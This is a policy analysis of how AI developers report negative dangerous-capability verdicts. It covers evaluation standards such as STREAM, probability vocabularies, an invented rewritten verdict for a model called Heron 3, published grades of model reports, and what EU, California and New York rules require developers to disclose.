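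*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term for these trials because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI models than without them. A developer that says it "found no uplift" could mean that the model made no difference, that it made people perform worse, or that the trial was too small to tell. Reporting a range, such as "the model changed the success rate by between −5 and +9 percentage points", would make clear which of these it meant.

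### Assumptions and expiry dates

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) address parts of a verdict that STREAM covers only briefly. They want evaluators to report their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout, and they list six kinds of background information, such as who carried out the evaluation and what access they had. They drew the list from 25 earlier papers, including work by Barnett and Thiergart on the unstated assumptions behind negative results. For the troubleshooting test, the developer would write "we assume that a novice can't succeed without expert help when an experiment fails". An expert who knows an easier method could then challenge the verdict without seeing the test questions.

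Staufer and colleagues also include "obsolescence criteria", which are changes after which readers should stop relying on a finding, such as substantial further training, new system components or a new use. These criteria would be particularly useful for negative verdicts, because a model that fails a cyber test today may pass it once it has a debugger. STREAM has a related criterion under which developers predict how much the model will improve in the next three to six months, or in the next one to two years if they publish its weights. Readers can use this prediction to judge how long the verdict is likely to last.

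Developers should also announce when a verdict no longer holds. SecureBio promises to publish corrections if it finds errors in its reports or changes its opinion. If developers made the same promise, readers would not have to search later documents, as they do for Claude Opus 4, to learn whether an open question had been settled.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains guidance from ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. It explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, but it recommends defining precisely what a test measures before running it, partly because this limits what anyone can claim afterwards. If a developer says its test measures "answering graduate-level science questions", a low score excludes that ability, but the developer needs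 a separate argument to exclude the ability to help with a weapon.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead assembles records automatically from existing databases. Each score comes with the benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. This should help readers see when two scores aren't comparable, such as results from the two formats of the Virology Capabilities Test. But the system relies mainly on already published information and leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems, so it can't supply a cut-off that the developer never set.

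The Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice is broader and less specific about verdicts. The institute recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, its limits and any conflicts of interest, and say whether the test is saturated. Neither this guidance nor SecureBio's principles require a cut-off or a falsification condition. An evaluator could follow both and still conclude that a model "does not appear to pose a significant risk" without saying what results would have changed that conclusion.

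### How much to publish about a missing ability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is mainly about who should see which information. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, proposes publishing main findings, general methods and limitations. It would share complete threat descriptions and detailed interpretations only with trusted experts, and keep a model's specific weaknesses private until someone has fixed them.

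The Forum's proposal conflicts with STREAM in some places. STREAM calls for a developer to publish its elicitation methods in detail unless they are sensitive. The Forum puts them in the middle tier by default, though it would allow a developer to publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation. A reader who knows only that the developer spent 500 hours can't tell whether the model had a debugger.

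The Forum reports that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* an ability. These experts argue that such results contain less that could help an attacker, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. This seems right, although the first reason assumes that the claim is correct. If a developer has wrongly cleared a model, the published details might help someone misuse the model. But outside experts would also be more likely to notice the error, and the developer could then add safeguards unless it had already released the weights.

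The Forum says developers may publish only general information, such as the overall risk level, about models that have crossed a threshold. It has no separate rule for a model whose developer "cannot rule out" the ability. An inconclusive finding would justify some secrecy because the model may be dangerous, and some openness because outsiders could help settle the question. Having different rules for models that have crossed a threshold would also let readers draw conclusions from how little a developer publishes. If a developer published long reports on its last four models and two paragraphs on the fifth, people would reasonably suspect that the fifth had crossed a threshold.

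### Official words for probability

A verdict can include a cut-off and a falsification condition and still omit how likely the developer thinks it is to be wrong. Other institutions have fixed vocabularies for stating likelihood. The UN climate panel defines its terms in guidance for report authors, and US intelligence agencies follow a directive on analytic standards.

| UN climate panel | Probability | US intelligence agencies | Probability |
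| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The scales often use the same word for different probabilities. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" for an intelligence analyst but only "about as likely as not" for a climate scientist. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic called severe, undetected misalignment "very unlikely". That would mean at most 10% on the climate panel's scale and between 5% and 20% on the intelligence agencies' scale. A developer that uses such words therefore has to say which scale it is using, and preferably print the numbers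 beside the words. Readers in the experiments by Budescu and by Wintle understood the words much better with the numbers beside them.

Both institutions also separate probability from confidence. The climate panel bases confidence on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Intelligence analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

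"Cannot rule out" combines how likely a model is to reach a capability threshold with how confident the developer is in that estimate. It could mean that the developer has good evidence of a 30% chance, or that it has hardly tested the model and can't give a useful estimate. These situations call for different responses, because more testing would help much more in the second. A developer could state likelihood and confidence separately: "We think there is a 20% to 40% chance that the model reaches the threshold. Our confidence in this estimate is low because we have run only two of six planned tests."

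Neither STREAM nor the Canadian guidance has a scale of this kind, although both call for numerical uncertainty about test scores. Developers could use the climate panel's scale or the intelligence scale unchanged for most capability verdicts. Both scales work less well for catastrophes, where the difference between a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 200,000 chance may be decisive. The climate panel's term for both is "exceptionally unlikely", and the intelligence scale has no term for anything below 1%.

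### A vague verdict rewritten

Suppose a developer writes this about an invented model:

> Our testing indicates that Heron 3 does not provide meaningful uplift toward biological weapons at this time.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues that the public needs to see what a developer tested, what it compared the result with, which threshold rule it applied, which safeguards were active, and what uncertainty remains. A verdict that included this information, met the STREAM criteria, and had an expiry date might read as follows. All details in the example are invented.

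> **Model.** We tested Heron 3 as of 4 May, before safety training, and released the same model with safety training on 18 May. **Threat.** We are concerned about people with a science degree and no laboratory experience who try to produce a known virus. We tested whether the model can give them expert-level help when an experiment fails. **Test and elicitation.** The model answered 200 multiple-choice questions on failed virology experiments. It could search the scientific literature and reason at length. Four engineers spent three weeks improving its prompts and tools. **Score.** The best set-up scored 46%. With other questions of the same kind, we would expect a score between 39% and 53% (95% interval). In March, before the test, we told an outside institute that we would treat a score below 60%, the undergraduate average, as strong evidence that the model lacks this ability. A higher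 score would have led to a laboratory trial. **What this excludes.** With these tools, Heron 3 can't troubleshoot virology experiments at an expert level. **What this does not exclude.** The model may help with planning, finding easier methods or obtaining materials, which we didn't test. Better tools might also raise its score above 60%. **Our judgement.** We think there is a 10% to 20% chance that novices with Heron 3 would succeed at least twice as often in a laboratory as novices with only internet search. Two of the nine people on our safety team wanted to run a laboratory trial before the release. **What would overturn this.** We will withdraw this verdict if anyone gets a score of 60% or more from Heron 3 on this test, or if a laboratory trial finds that it at least doubles novices' success rate. The verdict expires when we give the model new tools, or on 1 December at the latest.

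The rewritten verdict is much narrower. The developer originally denied "meaningful uplift" after testing only one way a model could provide it. Once the developer must state what the test excludes, it can no longer present the broader claim as a test result and has to offer it as a judgement with a probability.

That probability might also change the decision. A developer that follows an exclusion rule has to ask whether a 10% to 20% chance is low enough to go without stronger safeguards, a question that would not have come up with the original wording. Many people would say that chance is too high.

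The falsification condition that depends on a laboratory trial is still weak, since a trial can overturn the verdict only if someone runs one with enough participants to detect a doubling. The condition about the score is more useful because an outside tester with access to the model and the questions could check it within days.

If Heron 3 had scored 68% instead, most of the text could stay the same. Under "what this excludes", the developer would write "nothing about the model's ability to troubleshoot experiments" and would announce the laboratory trial it had promised. Readers could compare the two versions and see what had changed, which was very hard to do when OpenAI went from "on the cusp" to "treated as High".

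Few journalists would print the full text, so the developer also needs a short version they can quote. It could write: "Heron 3 scored too low on a laboratory-troubleshooting test to give expert help with that step. We didn't test other steps, and we estimate a 10% to 20% chance that the model would at least double a novice's success." A reporter could still quote only the first sentence, but would have to leave out the second deliberately.

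### Cost

Developers write model reports under commercial pressure, and longer verdicts take time. McCaslin and colleagues reply that they ask only for a clear account of work the developer has already done. In writing their own examples, they found that a few sentences were often enough. They also provide a three-page template and suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts those evaluators know best.

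This is convincing for facts such as the number of questions, but some of the information is expensive to obtain. In STREAM's example of a human baseline, 15 experts each get up to eight hours at $200 an hour, so a single test can cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. That is trivial for a company that trains leading models but could be a serious obstacle for a university group. Developers may leave out a human baseline if they explain why and offer another comparison. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would adjust the amount of disclosure to a system's possible impact and risk, which would spare small developers with harmless models most of the cost.

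Reuel and colleagues point out that people have rarely filled in such forms, and that checklists duplicate work. Their automatic records avoid this for information already public. A falsification condition takes only a minute to write, but the developer has to decide on it and may later have to act on it. Reluctance to make that commitment is probably a bigger obstacle than the time it takes to write one.

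### Dangerous details

A detailed report could show attackers which steps matter and how to get more out of a model. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold such details if they give them to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that organisation. Developers can also black out parts of a sample question and say how difficult it was compared with the rest. SecureBio says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it doesn't let AI developers remove unfavourable results.

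Most of the information a reader needs to interpret a negative verdict is safe to publish. An attacker learns almost nothing from "we set the cut-off at 60% before the test" or "the interval runs from 39% to 53%". The threat description is more sensitive, because it may reveal which obstacle experts consider the hardest to overcome. The developer could describe the threat in general terms and still publish the cut-off, the score and the falsification conditions.

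If later models learn the answers to published test questions in training, the test will overestimate their abilities. The Canadian institute therefore recommends holding back a large share of the questions. Developers who do so can still publish the score and explain what it means.

A statement from an outside organisation helps only if that organisation had enough time and access to check the details. "An independent institute has reviewed our methods" could describe a month of testing or a one-hour call. Developers would need to publish how long the review took and what the reviewers saw, which they could do safely.

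### False precision

A developer may have no sound basis for saying "10% to 20%", and the numbers could make a guess look like a measurement. The interval around a test score can mislead in a similar way, because it accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for the possibility that the test measures the wrong skill. Someone who reads "46%, with an interval from 39% to 53%" may think the uncertainty about the danger is equally small.

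This objection is partly right, because a number is especially misleading when the threshold is vague. Two experts can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether that counts as "meaningful" help, so a 30% chance of meaningful help mixes uncertainty about the model with disagreement about the word. It is better to estimate the chance of something observable, as in the Heron verdict, which gives the chance that a laboratory trial would find a doubling.

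A developer that decides to release a model has judged the risk to be low enough, and that judgment is still a guess if the developer leaves out the number. Readers who see only "unlikely" will also guess at the probability themselves. Publishing a wide range and the reason for it is more honest than giving a single figure or only the word "unlikely". If the developer's experts give answers between 2% and 40%, it can publish that range, and readers will see how little the experts know.

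If a developer gives numerical estimates, outsiders can also check whether they tend to be too low, although collecting enough verdicts and later evidence about each one would take years.

### Box-ticking

A developer could follow every rule in a standard and still mislead readers. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, a developer has to state the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, not just describe how it developed the test. Five people also tested a late draft on two real model reports, and the team then clarified the wording. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, however, warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming.

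STREAM's scoring is open to some gaming because every criterion counts equally. For a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, a developer could get 17 of 20 points, or 85%, without saying what the test scores mean, how they led to the conclusion or what would have changed it. That would look like a good result, but readers couldn't evaluate the conclusion. Such a report is insufficient under STREAM's own rule, but people who quote the percentage may not mention this. Publishing the marks for these three criteria separately would make the omissions obvious.

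Developers could also state a falsification condition that almost no model would ever meet. For example, a developer could write that it would have changed its verdict if every novice in a trial had produced a working virus. This might well earn credit because it names a result that would have changed the conclusion. Reviewers could detect the problem by asking what score a clearly dangerous model would get. If that model would also have received a negative verdict, the condition is worthless.

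STREAM deliberately keeps expert judgement to a minimum so that different reviewers reach similar scores. A checklist can therefore establish that a developer has published a cut-off, but experts still have to decide whether the cut-off is in the right place.

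## How far published reports meet those standards

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues graded three model reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three appeared between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies couldn't have written them to fit it. They were also among the most detailed reports of their time. Reed and colleagues excluded companies that had published no report on their leading model, or too little about chemistry and biology to grade, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its findings.

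### Sixteen criteria out of 23

For most tests, two of the three authors graded the reporting independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle their differences, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one author made the first assessment of the Gemini report because they were short of time. They sent draft grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

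All three authors had also helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was supposed to cover. Their agreement doesn't show that others would give the same grades, and they accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of theirs.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long questions on creating a biological threat | 8 of 22 |
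| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, its best result | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions, its best results | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also took the best grade that any test had earned on each criterion. A report that combined all these best practices would fully meet eight of the 23 criteria and partly meet another eight. With half a point for each criterion partly met, it would score 12 out of 23, or 52%. No company published such a report, but each could have come much closer by adopting the others' practices. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but left out the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported those scores without confidence intervals.

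No report even partly met any of the remaining seven criteria. One of these criteria is that the report include a sample question. Anthropic described its 33 questions on biological weapons only in general terms, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Publishing a single question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have shown which.

The comparison covers only benchmarks and leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, which included the most direct evidence about Opus 4. A low grade for Anthropic's benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how well it reported its other tests.

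### Expert scores beside Gemini's results

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on each test, but readers could not tell from this comparison whether it had reached a worrying level.

Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart, adding human experts' scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The redrawn chart suggested expert-level performance on all six tests, where the original had suggested modest progress. Google could have added these scores with almost no extra work, because other researchers had already tested the experts.

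The new chart is slightly unfair to Google, because the experts took the virology test in its harder format. Google's negative verdict may also have been right, since answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. But if Google had included the experts' scores, it could not have relied on readers thinking the model's scores were low, and would have had to explain why a model that matches experts on these tests still couldn't give dangerous help.

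In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman points out that Google never said whether it considered the model safe because it was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. If the verdict depended on the model being weaker, Google would have to reconsider it once a model overtook the experts. That has since happened on at least one test. SecureBio reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and an unreleased OpenAI model, which scored 52%, both outscored every expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test. Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for weapons, so it evidently doesn't treat the experts' score on this test as a limit.

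### What would have changed the verdict

Two STREAM criteria are most relevant to negative findings. A report should state which results would rule an ability in or out (criterion 1.ii) and what evidence would have falsified its overall conclusion (criterion 6.ii).

In listing the criteria that no report met, Reed and colleagues label sample questions 1.ii, but STREAM lists them as 1.iii. A reader who looked up 1.ii in STREAM would wrongly conclude that they had found no report stating what would rule an ability in or out. Reed and colleagues published their grades for 1.ii in a spreadsheet with the paper. By STREAM's wording, Anthropic should earn at least half a point on 1.ii for its long virology tasks, because it published cut-offs for ruling the ability out and in.

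On 6.ii, none of the three companies gave concrete falsification conditions. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for most tests, but it didn't explain how the results would combine, so readers can't tell which of Claude Sonnet 4's mixed results would have had to be different for Anthropic not to clear the model. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but didn't publish them.

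Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement to a fixed rule. They ask only that companies publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. Companies could still revise that set later.

Evaluators had been leaving out such information for some time. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. Eighteen gave at least some justification for their methods, but only 12 mentioned any assumptions, none comprehensively. Outside evaluators weren't reliably better. For example, two of METR's three reports got no points for assumptions. The average score for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15.

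### Stein-Perlman's charge against the companies

Stein-Perlman had reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 without a scoring system. His main criticism is that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety, and don't say what would change their minds. He compared six verdicts with the published results, covering biology and cybersecurity at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

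Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber abilities in Opus 4 without explaining how that fit with the model's strong results on two sets of network challenges, which Anthropic had named as key indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges in the first set, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. For the second set, three simulated networks, Anthropic gave no score and wrote only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The older model had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well.

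Stein-Perlman criticizes the developers' reasoning but doesn't claim that every verdict was wrong. He thinks Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its verdict was correct, and objects only that the company published no thresholds.

His main criticism doesn't depend on hand-picked cases, because he examined both kinds of verdict at all three companies. His second criticism, about poor elicitation, relies on cherry-picked examples of retests. Those examples can't establish his conclusion that models' real abilities are in general substantially stronger than reported. He was also the only grader and had no written rubric, which may be why he overstated how well o3 did against the experts.

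None of the three companies appears to have replied in public. The best defence came from a reader who commented on the post. The reader argued that current tests don't require a model to keep track of long projects or to learn as it works, so a model may score highly and still be safe in practice, and a very high threshold may be reasonable. But the reader couldn't see why Anthropic would then consider Opus 4 possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 not, and agreed that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem. If the companies share the reader's view of their tests, they could answer much of the criticism by explaining it in a paragraph.

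By August 2025, part of the dispute was moot. Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. For those models, the companies now had to show that their safeguards worked rather than that the abilities were missing. But negative verdicts soon returned. In November, Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below its alert threshold for weapons, and Anthropic later issued negative verdicts on its higher thresholds.

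### What reading a report can establish

Someone who grades only a report's text can find omissions, but an omission doesn't prove that the developer never did the work. A company that publishes no cut-off may have one in an internal file, as OpenAI did.

A careful reader can also find contradictions in a report without access to the model. For example, no group could have reached the upper cut-off in Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial. Such a contradiction weakens the support for a verdict, but the verdict may still be true. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right in 2024 that the models lacked dangerous cyber abilities, even though Meta's tests didn't show this.

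A fully documented evaluation can still reach a false verdict, and this error is harder to catch than the opposite one. Suppose a developer fully describes its tools, attempts, cut-off and confidence interval, but one of the tools crashed in every run and nobody noticed. The report could score very well on STREAM even though its negative verdict might be false. Someone would have to read the logs or rerun the test to discover the crash. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high score for complete documentation as evidence of a good evaluation.

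*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "auditing" for work in which outsiders assess a company's practices and verify its safety claims, using deep, secure access to non-public information. By that definition, neither Reed and colleagues nor Stein-Perlman carried out an audit.

### Assessments from 2026

No assessment published in 2026 seems to grade how well the newest model reports justify their verdicts. For the best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and the other four companies failed. The six indicators behind these grades include whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, how openly it describes its elicitation and whether outsiders review its work. None of the six covers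 whether the results support the conclusion, so a company with unexplained verdicts could still do well.

The experts complained that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are rarely quantitative, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. This agrees with what Reed and colleagues found in the model reports. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

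Stelling and colleagues (2025) grade the frameworks themselves in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In their March 2026 revision, a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median. The similarity to the 52% for combined model reports is a coincidence, since STREAM uses a different scale. In both cases, though, companies could improve a great deal by copying one another and would still fall far short of full marks.

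Two other efforts look at the reasoning. Samadi asks whether an outside reader can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. This is the right question for a negative verdict, but his comparison is one person's qualitative reading. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of developers' risk assessments and two rounds of assessment exercises in 2026, for which METR took no payment. The recommendations concern misalignment, control of AI agents and the pace of AI research, so they don't fill the gap for biological weapons. Stein-Perlman's website on companies' safety claims might have filled it, but according to the Future of Life Institute he last updated it in September 2025.

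No grades have been published for a report from late 2026, so the table below gives illustrative marks showing how criteria 1.ii and 6.ii might apply to two of Anthropic's September 2026 verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5. The marks cover only the verdicts and the reasons given with them. A proper assessment would go through every test in the system card and might find conditions stated there.

| Verdict | 1.ii: results that rule the ability in or out | 6.ii: evidence that would have changed the verdict |
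| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls short of CB-2 (novel chemical and biological weapons) | Half a point: Anthropic treats certain weaknesses as disqualifying but gives no range of scores | No points: Anthropic doesn't say whether fixing a weakness would reverse the verdict |
| No sustained doubling of the pace of AI development caused by AI | Half a point: there is a number, but no indication of how precisely Anthropic can measure the pace | Half a point: a sustained doubling caused by AI would have contradicted the verdict |

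A strict grader might give no credit for the first mark, because a list of weaknesses isn't a test score. The second row also falls outside STREAM's scope, since the current version covers only chemistry and biology.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, published about six months after the Opus 4 report that Reed and colleagues graded, would probably have done better on 6.ii. Anthropic had decided in advance which survey answers would count against its verdict on AI research, and had registered cut-offs for its virology trial. It then became less specific again as its models saturated the tests. Saturation justifies dropping a cut-off on an easy benchmark, but Anthropic could have set a new one for the evidence it now relies on. For CB-2, it could have announced that it would reverse its verdict if expert graders gave two or more of the participants' plans at least 7 out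 of 10 for feasibility.

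## What laws and codes require a report to say

In spring 2025, no law required companies to state concretely what would have changed their conclusions, and none of those whose reports Reed and colleagues graded had done so. In the European Union, developers can now sign a code of practice that commits them to telling regulators something close to this. US states ask for less evidence, but California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Illinois will require annual audits.

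### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55(1): developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties do not include publishing the conclusions of an evaluation.

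The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

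Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers are based on what a model can do, and must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Once a model reaches the highest tier, the signatory has to add another, so it always has a negative finding to defend. Measure 1.1 also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and to explain their assumptions. A date range with reasons would be more useful to readers than the phrase "on the cusp".

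Measure 4.2 allows signatories to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. This resembles an exclusion rule, since a signatory that hasn't yet made that determination can't proceed. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it can rely on safeguards as well as on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities.

### Margins, elicitation and reasons that may fail

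Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it writes a model report for the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the developer decided to proceed.

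The justification must include the safety margins. Under Measure 4.1, a margin must account for possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, later improvements in the model, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. Suppose a developer's next tier starts at a score of 60 on a laboratory-troubleshooting test, and its new model scores 52. If outside testers with better tools had raised the scores of its last three models by 5, 9 and 12 points, a margin of 8 would have been too small in two of the three cases. The developer would need a reason to expect a smaller increase this time. The Code requires a margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size.

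Under Measure 7.3, the developer reports all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, how it scored the tests and elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with any applicable human baselines. It also provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official reading these samples might notice that a tool crashed in every run, which even a complete description of the test might not reveal.

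The failure conditions in Measure 7.2 resemble STREAM's falsification conditions, but they concern the future. A developer could write that its justification would fail if the model got access to automated laboratory equipment, without saying which test score would have led it to the opposite verdict before release. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if a failure condition comes true and materially undermines the justification. Better evaluation methods can also require an update, so a retest like Project Zero's in 2024 might require one today. For its most capable models, a signatory updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

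The Code doesn't require a numerical probability. Measure 3.4 accepts a qualitative risk score such as "moderate".

### Who sees the European report

Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send the justification and the failure conditions without delay.

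Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of the report with high-level descriptions of the results, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. A signatory could therefore give officials a full account of its cut-offs and margins while telling the public only that the model "does not meet the threshold".

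The usefulness of the unredacted report depends on whether the AI Office has people who can judge it. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that the existing staff were few and under constant deadlines.

Outsiders can check some verdicts after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. These rules would give a tester who doubts a negative verdict a real chance to refute it.

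A developer doesn't have to publish the summary or give this access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2.1, a model can meet the first condition for being a reference by having been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 meets that condition by date alone, although Anthropic had not ruled out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. The developer also has to know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. As in any relative assessment, a mistake in the verdict on the reference model would carry over to the new model.

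### What California makes public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and must also publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds, and comply with it (section 22757.12(a)).

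When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took under its framework (section 22757.12(c)(2)). A system card containing this information is enough. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to follow industry best practices in these disclosures.

On a literal reading, an invented developer could satisfy the requirement for biological weapons with four sentences:

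> We assessed whether the model could help people make biological weapons. The model does not meet the threshold. One outside organisation tested it. We applied the safeguards in our framework for models below the threshold.

The section doesn't mention cut-offs, elicitation, confidence intervals or falsification conditions, though a court might expect more from a "summary". Developers may also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the originals for five years.

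A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others for purposes other than development or evaluation. The report for Astra was therefore not yet due when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability. For unreleased models, large developers send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and section 22757.13(f) exempts these summaries from public records requests.

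### Does the ban on misleading statements reward hedging?

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models (section 22757.12(e)). Large developers may not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks. A negative finding could fall under both rules, since it concerns a danger and implies that the framework requires no stronger safeguards. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

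The ban's wording suggests that hedged verdicts are safer than flat denials, though this is an inference, not a settled legal view. Suppose a developer writes that its model cannot help novices make a weapon, and a later test shows that it can. The developer would have to argue that its false statement was reasonable at the time, and a court might then examine how many attempts the model got and which tools it had. If the developer had written "we cannot rule out" the ability, the later test would not have made the statement false.

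But hedged sentences can mislead too. If a developer's staff privately thought there was an 80% chance that a model had reached a threshold, the attorney general could argue that "we have not determined whether it has" was misleading, even if literally true. A narrow negative is safer than a hedge or a broad negative. A statement such as "The model scored 46% with these tools, below the cut-off of 60% that we had set" stays true whatever later tests show. The ban might therefore encourage developers to be more precise, although a vague hedge takes less work to write.

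A developer can also reduce its legal risk by saying less. A model report must still include certain summaries, but SB 53 does not require a chief scientist to explain a conclusion to a reporter, as Jared Kaplan did for Claude Opus 4.

So far there is little sign that California's SB 53 has changed how developers word their verdicts. Anthropic wrote "not yet determined" about Opus 4 in May 2025, four months before California enacted the law. In July 2026, with the law in force, OpenAI still wrote that none of three models reached High in AI self-improvement. The financial incentive is also weak. Section 22757.15 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Amendments to the bill had added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a California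 State Assembly committee analysis. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones.

### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act bans false or misleading statements. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large developers face stricter requirements.

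An outsider will probably learn about as much from a New York report as from a Californian one. The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If its powers extend that far, the office could require developers to state their cut-offs and elicitation methods without a new law.

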